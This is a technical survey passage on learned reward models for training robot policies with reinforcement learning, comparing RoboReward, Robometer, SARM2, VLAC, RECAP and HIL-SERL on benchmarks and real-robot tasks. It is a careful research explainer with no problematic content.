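The videos come from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment to avoid overweighting repetitive ones. In RoboArena, people set tasks for competing robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. RoboArena contains natural failures, but they all come from one type of robot.

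To obtain failures on other robots, Lee and colleagues manufactured them from the successes. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the same video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did at least move the pepper, and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Several models share the work:

1. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, describes the scene and the robot's actions, using one frame per second.
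2. It then plans four ways in which the video could fall short of an instruction, ordered from worst to best.
3. A smaller language model writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions against the video and the scoring scale, and rejects inconsistent sets, which the smaller model then has to rewrite.

The other method keeps the instruction but cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point, so the robot seems to have stopped before finishing. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too.

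The process is far too slow to run during RL. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, on 45,072 examples drawn from its output and the RoboArena scores. Each trained model produces a score in a single pass. No task description appears in both the training and the test data.

They then retrained the smaller model without some of the manufactured failures. The errors below are average distances from the correct score on the five-point scale. The first column averages the errors over 23 groups of test videos, including RoboArena. The last row shows the original VLM's errors before any of this training.

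| Training data | Error, all groups | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training the model without manufactured failures made it considerably worse. One would expect this if the model had learned to give the maximum score to videos from most robots.

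The gain from 1.450 to 0.845 shows that manufactured failures teach a model to recognise manufactured failures on new tasks. In 22 of the groups, the test failures came from the same process as the training failures. In the other group, RoboArena, the failures are natural, and training on manufactured ones made no real difference. People checked every test label, but they saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning as they did, which may have influenced them. The experiment doesn't show whether manufactured failures help with natural failures on robots other than RoboArena's.

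There is reason for doubt, because manufactured failures all show a competent robot that either does a different task properly or does the right task but stops early. They don't show the robot dropping a shirt or closing its gripper on air, unless the original demonstration happened to include such a mistake. A model could score well on these examples by checking whether the right object ended up in the right place, and still miss a poor grasp or a shirt crumpled at the back.

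### Robometer

Robometer, the model that Liang and colleagues trained, also uses real failures. Its dataset contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including simulated tasks and failed attempts. Many of the failures have no progress label, so the model learns from them by comparison. A successful attempt to fold a shirt is better than a failed attempt to fold the same shirt, even if nobody can agree how far the failed attempt got.

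In training, the model takes an instruction and two videos, with eight frames from each so that length doesn't give away the better one. It starts from the smaller version of Qwen3-VL and learns three outputs, whose losses add up:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress output covers each frame of the first video. For a successful recording of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is the time label $t/T$. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels between 0 and 1, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of those levels. If a frame could show either the second stage or the fourth, the model can put some probability on each.

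The model also produces the success output for each frame. Its target is 1 at the last frame of a successful recording and 0 at every earlier frame. Most targets are therefore 0, so the loss gives extra weight to the frames whose target is 1. Both outputs depend only on the current and earlier frames, so the model can also score an attempt still under way.

For its preference output, Robometer reads two videos together and predicts the probability that the first fulfils the instruction better than the second. The Bradley-Terry method instead scores each clip separately and compares the scores. Because Robometer doesn't compute the preference from its progress numbers, the preference loss can improve those numbers only by changing the network that all three outputs share.

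Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways:

- **Better and worse attempts.** Both videos show the same task, but one attempt succeeded or got further.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction belongs to only one of the videos, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- **Rewound videos.** Part of a successful recording plays forwards and then backwards. If a fold plays to the two-thirds mark and rewinds to the one-third mark, its progress target rises to 0.67 and falls to 0.33. The version that only plays forwards is the preferred one.

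Rewinding videos gives the reward model examples of lost progress, such as a shirt coming unfolded, which RoboReward's shortened videos don't provide. But real failures seldom look like reversed successes. A dropped shirt, for example, doesn't rise back into the gripper. Zhang and colleagues caution that synthetic failures must stay physically plausible, or the policy may later exploit the reward model's errors in recognizing failure.

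Liang and colleagues trained versions with parts removed to find out what each part contributed, and tested them on 976 new recordings made at three institutions. In the table, "agreement with time" is the correlation between reward and elapsed time in successful videos. "Ranking" measures how well the final rewards order failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct one. The last column is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures, out of a maximum of 1.

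| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, no failed attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained without preferences gave rewards that tracked time almost perfectly in successful videos, but it gave failures nearly the same final reward as successes. Agreement with time hardly changed between versions of the model, so tests on successful videos alone would have missed the difference in how they scored failures.

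Preferences improved ranking more than real failures did. With no failed attempts in the data, the comparisons had to come largely from rewound videos and mismatched instructions, so these manufactured failures did help in ranking recordings of new attempts. This is better evidence for manufactured failures than RoboReward's experiment provides. In a smaller test in simulation, failed attempts helped more than preferences. Preferences raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74, and 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. Those failures came from the same simulator as the test, which may explain why they helped more.

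Pretraining mattered most. When Liang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a network without such pretraining and trained it on the same recordings, the ranking score fell to 0.01. A million recordings were apparently not enough for the network to learn from scratch what an instruction means and what the objects in a video are.

### How the score enters training

A developer can use a score as a reward, either once per attempt or at every step, or use it to select data. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward's score once, at the end of each attempt. This requires only one query per attempt, and the model can use the whole video, but the learning algorithm then has to determine which movements contributed to the score. In their robot experiments, an attempt lasted at most 70 steps and the discount factor was 0.97, so a reward at the end of the longest attempts still counted for about 12% of its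 value at the start. A task as long as folding a shirt would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

With a score at every step, the learner gets feedback sooner on whether a movement helped. Robometer provides these scores, and Liang and colleagues also used its success output to end attempts automatically. For a two-stage task, they used a VLM to split the instruction, and the robot moved to the second stage when the success output indicated that the first was complete. People only had to reset the scene. Because the reward model controls when an attempt ends as well as its score, a false detection of success ends the attempt early and gives the policy credit for whatever it was doing.

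Large reward models are slow, which limits how often they can score an attempt. The progress model of Wu and colleagues took 0.36 seconds per query, enough time for a robot controlled 50 times a second to make 18 movements. In their simulated experiments, they queried it every ten steps and reused the answer in between. Querying twice as often did not improve results, perhaps because the scene had hardly changed. Their model for comparing two frames took about seven seconds because it wrote out its reasoning first. Progress rewards given during an attempt also have faults when a policy trains hard against them.

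Reward models can also improve imitation learning by selecting which recordings the policy copies. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts by the base policy at each of four real tasks. They scored up to ten frames from each attempt and averaged the three highest scores, so that the result would not depend on a single frame with a mistakenly high score or on a final view blocked by the arm. They then included the best attempts several times in the training data and omitted the worst. If an attempt started well but went wrong, they kept only the part up to shortly after its highest score.

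Chen and colleagues do the selection step by step, weighting each step of a demonstration by how much the score rose:

$$w_t=\min\{\exp(\beta\,(r_t-r_{t-1})),\ w_{\max}\}$$

With $\beta=1$, a step that raises the score by 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged, and a step that lowers it by 1 counts 0.37 times as much. The cap $w_{\max}$ stops a single jump in the score from dominating. The policy still copies bad steps a little, because every weight is positive.

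A reward model doesn't have to be as accurate for selection as for RL. Its scores only have to rank existing recordings roughly correctly, and a policy training on a fixed set can't search for new behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. Bad scores can still do harm. When Wu and colleagues selected attempts with a VLM that wasn't trained as a reward model, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%.

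RL developers also choose between a yes-or-no reward and a progress reward. Lee and colleagues compared them on three simulated tasks, giving the reward once per attempt. They trained the same VLM to output success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels. Policies trained on either progress reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on the learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse. The true reward was also yes-or-no, so a lack of information in that kind of reward can't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress is easier to learn. One likely reason is that a progress model that is unsure about a nearly finished task can output 4 instead of 5, which is a much smaller error than a wrong yes-or-no answer.

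Two other simulated comparisons also favour progress rewards, though by very different amounts. On two tasks, Liang and colleagues found that learning from Robometer's score at every frame took a quarter to a half as much practice as learning from a plain success signal. Wu and colleagues started from a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time. RL raised this to 58.9% with their progress reward and to 57.0% with their yes-or-no reward. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by two or three points, so the difference between the two rewards could easily be chance. Even the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, which left little room for any reward model to show a large gain.

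## The case that better reward models are the missing piece

Pretrained policies now often succeed at a new task on some attempts, and newer RL algorithms need much less practice to improve them. Lee and colleagues, who include the prominent robot-learning researchers Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, argue that the reward is now a key bottleneck. They point out that recent projects using RL to improve general-purpose policies all rely on a person to score the attempts or on a hand-written reward. Both require human work for each new task, which limits how many tasks a robot can practise.

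The Robometer paper adds that the model can learn from failed attempts without progress labels, so it should improve as robots produce more failed attempts.

Both teams train with an algorithm called DSRL. Their base policies turn random noise into a movement through a series of small corrections. DSRL leaves the base policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it, so it searches among movements the policy can already produce. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 attempts at the maximum length. With a person scoring the attempts, this raised success from 5% to 75% on one task and from 10% to 90% on another. Google's 2018 grasping project used 580,000 attempts. That project involved a whole bin of unfamiliar objects, so the comparison is not fair, but training clearly takes far fewer attempts now.

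Those two results show that the algorithm and the base policy work when the scores are right. The argument also requires that a model can supply correct scores often enough.

### The comparison with language models

The precedent is language model training. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a well-folded shirt. But pretrained language models already gave some good answers, and a reward model fitted to people's preferences let RL train them further on answers that no person had read. Robots now have pretrained policies too, and the hope is that reward models will let RL train those further as well. Lee and colleagues cite the work on language models, and their benchmark is a robotics counterpart to RewardBench, which tests reward models for language.

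The comparison with language models is weakest on how long an attempt takes relative to judging it. A computer can generate many answers in the time a person takes to read one, so in language the human judge was the slow part. A robot may need two minutes to fold a shirt, and a person needs a few seconds to see whether it succeeded. Replacing that person with a reward model saves little time unless the robot can also reset the scene and practise unattended.

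A reward model that scores written answers also reads everything the user would read, but one that scores video may not see the back of a folded shirt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss failures caused by either until they become visible.

Learned rewards account for only part of RL's success with language models. In mathematics and programming, developers can often compare an answer with a known result or run the code against tests. Household tasks rarely allow such checks, so robots would have to rely on learned rewards more than language models did.

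Another difference is that VLMs have seen very little video of robots failing, whereas a model that has read enough essays to write one can also judge one fairly well. Lee and colleagues find that VLMs are much worse at scoring robots than at judging text and images. More robot video could plausibly close this gap, which is the part of the problem that RoboReward and Robometer address.

### How accurate the models are

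Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on RoboRewardBench, their benchmark of 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot. RoboReward 8B, the larger of their two models, had the lowest error on the five-point scale, averaged over the same 23 groups of videos as before. The table shows six of the 22. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots, and Qwen3-VL 8B is the starting point for RoboReward 8B.

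| Model | Error, all groups | Error, RoboArena | Error, two-armed towel videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 1.366 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 1.085 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 2.070 |

If the five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The best model reduces that error by a little under half.

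GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability, because it helped create and check most of the test labels. In RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B with no reward training. Reward training lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 25% across all groups but by only 9% in RoboArena, even though the training data included 7,337 RoboArena examples. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the test videos but counts as only one of 23 groups, so it has little effect on the ranking.

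Accuracy varies widely between robots and settings. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms reaching for a towel and unfolding it. None of the 22 models had an error below 1.0 on the towel videos, and reward training increased Qwen3-VL 8B's error on them. There are only 71 of these videos, but they are the only group devoted entirely to cloth, so the results are a bad sign for using these models to train robots on tasks such as laundry.

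The ranking includes nothing newer than December 2025, so newer general-purpose models may well do better.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with several other reward models on their 976 recordings. Robometer had a ranking score of 0.64, while the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.47. The two RoboReward models finished in the opposite order on RoboRewardBench. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so more than half of its lead seems to come from its larger and more varied training data. GPT-5 mini scored only 0.19, but it was tested with GVL, a method that shuffles the frames and sets a rather different task. Each team's model came first in that team's own test, so neither test is a sound basis for picking a winner.

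Cloth was difficult in this comparison too. Liang and colleagues also tested how well the models detected failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks. They used a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81, but its lowest score was 0.58, on folding a towel.

### Two tasks on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a WidowX, a small robot arm, on two tasks: picking up a toy monkey and putting it on a yellow towel, and pulling out a drawer. For each task, they trained the same base policy in three separate runs. In one, a person gave 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. In the other two, the score came from RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which rated attempts from 1 to 5 without extra training for these tasks. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated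 here from the published success rates. They show roughly which true success rates are compatible with the results of 20 trials.

| Scores from | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No RL (base policy) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Person | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |

Twenty trials are enough to show that training with RoboReward worked, because the intervals before and after training don't overlap on either task. But measuring how close RoboReward comes to a human scorer would take more trials. If the two policies on the monkey task were equally good, a gap of five or more successes would still occur about one time in five. Reliably detecting a true difference between 50% and 75% takes nearly 60 trials of each policy, and detecting one between 80% and 90% takes about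 200. If "decent" means within ten percentage points of the human-scored policy, RoboReward's result is just good enough on the drawer task and too low on the monkey task, but more trials could change either conclusion.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. A second run with the same reward model could produce a noticeably better or worse policy. The two tasks were new to RoboReward, but its training data included 3,826 examples from the same type of arm.

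Gemini made some basic mistakes. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, a 2 to one that opened it, and another 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first of these videos, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box, although the robot had failed to grasp the handle. They suggest that the model describes what usually happens in such videos rather than what happened in this one. They think mistakes like this also help explain the remaining gap between RoboReward and the human scorer.

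### Results on other robots

Liang and colleagues ran similar experiments on a Franka arm, starting from π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. With Robometer's scores, success at putting a bowl on the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes. With scores from the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a task with two stages, the policy trained with RoboReward did not improve at all. Liang and colleagues did not train a policy on human scores, so their results don't show how far Robometer falls short of a person.

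*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots trained with a model called VLAC went from about 30% to about 90% success on four tasks within 200 attempts. VLAC takes two images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. It also detects when the task is done. Training was often unstable, however, and a robot's performance could deteriorate almost beyond recovery if it went too long without a success. Zhai and colleagues therefore also had people place the robot in situations where it often failed and demonstrate what it could not discover alone. With this help, the robot needed fewer attempts and reached up to 100% success.

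*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model on two longer tasks, in which a two-armed robot had to fold shorts or wipe letters off a whiteboard. The model first identifies which of 21 basic actions the robot is performing, such as pulling or pouring, and then estimates how much of the task remains. This estimate resembles a value function but serves as a reward at every step. SARM2 is less general than the other models. It learned from demonstrations of ten tasks, including the two in the robot experiment, and people labelled about 100 of the robot's own attempts.

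Wu and colleagues used their progress model to select recordings for imitation, so their results don't come from RL, but they have the most trials. In the table, "before" is the starting policy, prior to any practice or selection, and the second-to-last column shows the result of using other scores with the same starting policy.

| Scores from | Task | Robot | Before | After | With other scores | Trials per figure |
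|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | Bowl onto table | Franka arm | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 4B: 55% | 20 |
| Robometer | Corn into pot, then lid on | Franka arm | 20% | 70% | RoboReward 4B: 20% | 20 |
| VLAC, Zhai and colleagues | Four tasks | PiPER arm | about 30% | about 90% | none | 10 |
| SARM2, Chen and colleagues | Fold flat shorts | Two YAM arms | 58% | 100% | Person: 58%; Robometer, retrained: 83% | 12 |
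| SARM2 | Fold crumpled shorts | Two YAM arms | 33% | 67% | Person: 17%; Robometer, retrained: 42% | 12 |
| SARM2 | Clean whiteboard | Two YAM arms | 50% | 90% | Person: 55%; Robometer, retrained: 65% | 20 |
| Progress model, Wu and colleagues | Toy giraffe into bowl | One of two platforms | 38% | 57% | Qwen3-VL: 45% | 60 |
| Progress model | Can onto cube | One of two platforms | 43% | 55% | Qwen3-VL: 32% | 60 |
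| Progress model | Open drawer | One of two platforms | 47% | 62% | Qwen3-VL: 18% | 60 |
| Progress model | Pull out tissue | One of two platforms | 8% | 88% | Qwen3-VL: 95% | 60 |

These results are strong evidence that model-given rewards can improve a policy on a real robot, though many of the individual figures could easily be off by 20 points. With ten trials, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate between 11% and 60%, and 9 successes with one between 60% and 98%. Gains of that size on four tasks are still very unlikely to be luck. The team that built each reward model also chose the tasks, and every base policy already succeeded some of the time.

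Robometer also helped when the robot did no new practice. Liang and colleagues used a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings to train policies for two tasks on a low-cost arm that was not in Robometer's training data. They report that Robometer gave an average success rate 2.4 times that of the best alternative. In another experiment, Robometer selected useful segments from a collection of unlabelled robot recordings. Policies trained on those segments succeeded in about two-thirds of trials on each of two tasks, compared with at most 15% for other selection methods.

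### Does accuracy on recordings predict success on a robot?

Testing a reward model on recordings takes hours, while training robots with it takes days or weeks, so it would be very useful if the test results predicted how well the training would work. The main evidence that they do is a correlation of 0.83 between the two, which Lee and colleagues found on three simulated tasks. They took the original VLM and versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training, measured each one's error on recordings it had not seen, and ran RL with each until the policy stopped improving. A straight line fitted to their results would account for about 69% of the variation in success (0.83 squared).

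The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a half-trained reward model gives worse results than a fully trained one. It is weaker evidence about which of two good models to choose. The data points all come from versions of a single model, some with little or no training, judging the same three tasks the model was trained on. Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows. RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini differ by only 0.026 on the benchmark, so a correlation measured across much larger differences is little help in predicting which of them would train the better policy.

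Other results are consistent with the correlation. In the real-robot test, RoboReward had a lower benchmark error than Gemini and produced better policies, although that comparison involves only two models and two tasks. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks with the full Robometer method and with reduced versions. The full version ranked attempts better, and its policies learned faster on average over five runs.

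The results were less clear when Wu and colleagues tried other reward models in the simulated experiment where their own progress model had raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%. The policy reached 57.4% with Robometer, but only 53.4% with RoboReward 8B, which had the best score on RoboRewardBench. The differences are small enough that RoboReward probably did no harm, but it showed no benefit either. It was also used in an unfamiliar way, to score unfinished attempts every ten steps instead of each finished attempt once, and a model that scores finished attempts accurately may not give useful scores partway through.

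VLAC is a more extreme case. It scored 0.08 in the ranking test of Liang and colleagues, barely better than chance, yet Zhai and colleagues used it to raise success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90%. VLAC may have worked well there because the scenes in its developers' laboratory were familiar. Its training data included 15 hours of manipulation that they had recorded themselves, while the recordings of Liang and colleagues came from places not in that data. A reward model's accuracy on the robot and scene at hand may therefore matter much more than its place in a general ranking. If so, a team with one robot can do well with a mediocre reward model, but these successes are weaker evidence than they first appear that a single model could work for any robot in any home.

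Lee and colleagues don't report training a policy with GPT-5 mini as the reward model, which would be a more direct test and easy to run. On the benchmark videos from the WidowX arm, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.53, compared with 0.77 for RoboReward 8B and 1.00 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. If accuracy on recordings predicts policy success, GPT-5 mini should produce the best policies of the three, unless its part in making the labels inflated its accuracy.

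### More feedback than a person can give

A reward model can score every moment of an attempt, which no person could do for long. This is a better reason to want the model than the fairly weak one of saving a person a few seconds per attempt. The SARM2 experiment is the best evidence for this, because it compares a learned reward with human labels on long tasks.

Chen and colleagues began with one policy for each task and gave it three rounds of practice. In one version, a person recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, while in another, SARM2 scored every step. The policies trained with SARM2 succeeded more often on flat shorts (12 of 12 trials against 7), crumpled shorts (8 of 12 against 2) and the whiteboard (18 of 20 against 11). For each task, equally good policies would produce a gap that large only about 3–4% of the time. With human labels, success on crumpled shorts fell from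 4 of 12 to 2 of 12, though that drop could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues blame the lack of detail in the labels, since flattening crumpled shorts alone takes about three minutes.

The experiment changed both the source of the scores and how often they arrived, so human scores given at the end of each stage, such as when the shorts were flat, might have worked as well as SARM2's. The result is also better evidence for a reward model fitted to its tasks than for a general one. Robometer, given the same extra training, produced policies that fell between the other two on all three tests. No single test showed a large enough gap between Robometer and SARM2 to rule out chance, but SARM2 did better on all three.

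Even with the learned reward, an operator still had to reset the scene between attempts by crumpling the shorts again. The same person could also press a button to record whether the last fold succeeded.

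## The case for practice on real robots with human-judged outcomes

If someone has to stand beside the robot to crumple the shorts, that person can also judge each attempt, and a general reward model would save them only one button press per attempt. Researchers at Physical Intelligence have built two training methods that use these human judgments. Their results are the best evidence that RL can work on hard tasks with only a person's verdict at the end of each attempt and a learned value function that assigns credit to moments within it. On this view, RL can progress without a general reward model, though one would be convenient.

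In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence said that performance on the tasks chosen for π∗0.6 levelled off when the team kept collecting demonstrations in the same way. The company therefore turned to practice, using a method called RECAP to let the robots learn from their own attempts.

### How RECAP works

The main difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which actions caused a good or bad outcome. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot handling a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips the portafilter at a bad angle, it struggles to insert it some time later. The person's verdict of "failed" comes later still and covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify the grip as the mistake.

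RECAP proceeds as follows:

1. The team trains the value function, and then the policy, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. It fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
4. The team fine-tunes the value function on all the data for the task so far, and uses it to label each of the robot's actions positive or negative.
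5. It fine-tunes the policy on the same data, good and bad, with each action's label as an extra piece of text in the input: "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

Steps 3 to 5 make up one round. Both models start each round from their pretrained versions, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift. When the robot is at work, its input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that received that label. The robot no longer needs the value function.

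The reward, as before, is −1 for each step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. The value function is trained to predict, at each recorded step, the total reward that followed, so one human judgment of a 10,000-step attempt yields 10,000 training examples. The team rescales these totals for each task to run from −1 to 0 and divides that range into 201 bins. Like Robometer's progress output, the predicted value is a probability-weighted average of the bins.

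RECAP calculates each advantage over 50 steps, or one second:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $V$ is the value function. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team sets separately for each task. According to Amin and colleagues, about 30% of the demonstration data passes the threshold in pretraining, and later about 40% of the robots' own attempts generally do. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, only about 10% of the data passed. A stricter threshold pushes the policy harder towards the fastest behaviour.

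Amin and colleagues always label an operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the operator's corrections are good, and they acknowledge that people can't guarantee this.

### A five-second example

Suppose a robot takes five seconds to lock a portafilter into the machine, and a person marks the attempt a success. The numbers below are invented, and values are in steps instead of the rescaled units. The threshold for this task is +80.

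| Second | What happens | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm carries the portafilter to the machine | −400 | −340 | +10 | Negative |
| 2 | The portafilter tilts and jams against the rim | −340 | −420 | −130 | Negative |
| 3 | An operator takes over and levels it | −420 | −350 | +20 | Positive (correction) |
| 4 | The robot slides it into place | −350 | −200 | +100 | Positive |
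| 5 | The robot turns the handle until it locks | −200 | 0 | +150 | Positive |

Each advantage is the change in value minus 50 for the steps taken. The first second went slightly better than expected, but its label is negative because its advantage of +10 is below the threshold. The third second would also have been labeled negative if the robot had done it without help. In practice, the advantage is calculated at every step, not once a second.

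The advantages add up to +150, which is the difference between the actual total reward, −250, and the −400 that the value function predicted at the start. The person's verdict and the elapsed time determine this sum, and the value function divides it among the five seconds.

### Why the policy trains on its failures too

With labels in the input, the policy can learn from all the data and still favour the better actions. Training only on the good actions would be simpler, but it would waste data.

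Suppose the robot has two ways of gripping the portafilter. It uses the first 80% of the time, and 25% of those attempts are labeled positive. It uses the second 20% of the time, and 75% of those attempts are labeled positive. Positive labels then make up 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35% of the data, and the second grip accounts for 0.15 / 0.35 = 43% of them. A policy that has learned the data well will choose the second grip 43% of the time when its input includes "Advantage: positive", up from 20%.

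The general formula has an exponent, $\beta$, that strengthens the effect:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\propto\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{positive},o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ the formula gives 43%, and with $\beta=2$ it gives 69%. Amin and colleagues use $\beta=1$ by default. They found that high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate values of $\beta$ only where these helped.

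The formula can only change the weight of actions already in the data, so a third, better grip that nobody has tried gets none. New behaviour has to come from randomness in the policy or from an operator, and Amin and colleagues describe their approach to exploration as relatively naive.

The team compared RECAP with two established ways of using the same advantages, on T-shirts and shorts. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) copies all the recorded actions but gives much more weight to those with high advantages. It produced a fairly reliable but slow policy. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) makes actions with positive advantages more probable, in small steps. It requires the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a policy that produces movements by refining random noise. The team had to approximate this probability and keep the updates very small, which made training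 stable but not very effective. Neither method improved much on the policy trained with demonstrations.

All three methods used the same robot data, but only RECAP started from a model pretrained with advantage labels. Some of its lead may therefore come from that pretraining rather than from how it used the robots' practice.

### Results on coffee, laundry and boxes

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and cut the failure rate by about half, compared with the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, where the team measured success on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of the 11 item types.

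Much of the espresso gain must come from speed. If the final policy failed at most 10% of the time and practice had halved its failure rate, the earlier policy already succeeded at least 80% of the time. The extra successes would then raise hourly output by at most about an eighth, and the rest of the doubling in output would have to come from working faster. In the company's announcement, Amin and colleagues write that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which doesn't fit the figures in their paper.

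One of the robots also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Others assembled chocolate boxes in a factory. Long runs are good evidence of endurance, but they don't replace a success rate measured over a fixed number of trials.

RECAP needed a few hundred to about two thousand attempts per task:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
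|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 a round, two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Chocolate boxes | 600 seconds | 600 a round, two rounds | 360 a round |

The espresso attempts took at most about 47 hours of robot time, and one round of box attempts at most 160 hours, based on the time limit for each attempt. Each round of training took about 200 hours on average, and between 20 and 520 hours overall, on a single Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, the H100. Eight H100s working together would finish an average round in about a day. Running the value function during training added only 5–10% to the training time.

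Performance did not always improve steadily from one round to the next. For T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mostly improved speed. For boxes, the number completed per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. A team that stopped after one round might have concluded that the method slowed box assembly.

Corrections and unassisted practice appear to help in different ways. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Tobi Springenberg, also of Physical Intelligence, described a robot that pressed down on the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Corrections in about 30 to 50 attempts made it much gentler. But operators find it hard to correct a robot that already works about as fast as they do, and corrections can't easily teach it to go faster. Consistent with this, the laundry policy did worse when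 Amin and colleagues left the unassisted attempts out of training. A test that required the T-shirt's collar to face up also showed that practice could remove one specific mistake.

### Precise tasks in a few hours

RECAP retrains a large model between rounds of practice on tasks that take minutes, such as making coffee or folding laundry. For short tasks that require precision, much smaller networks can learn while the robot practises.

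*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises while an operator corrects it. Its tasks included assembling parts of a computer, fitting a timing belt and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Half of each batch of training data comes from the demonstrations and half from practice, so early failures don't outnumber the few good examples. The policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all of the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, their success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they completed tasks 1.8 times as fast.

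During practice, however, HIL-SERL's reward comes from a success detector rather than a person. The detector is trained separately for each task before practice begins, and it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The results therefore support only part of the case for human-judged outcomes. They show that a yes-or-no reward can be enough for difficult tasks, and that a detector trained for a single task can supply it. Luo and colleagues chose this kind of reward because detailed progress rewards take time to design for each task and aren't feasible for some complex tasks.

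HIL-SERL's policies also start almost from scratch, with only a standard pretrained network for processing images. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a later paper, criticises this kind of method because RL has to learn the entire task, including the easy parts. It also points out that such methods do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes.

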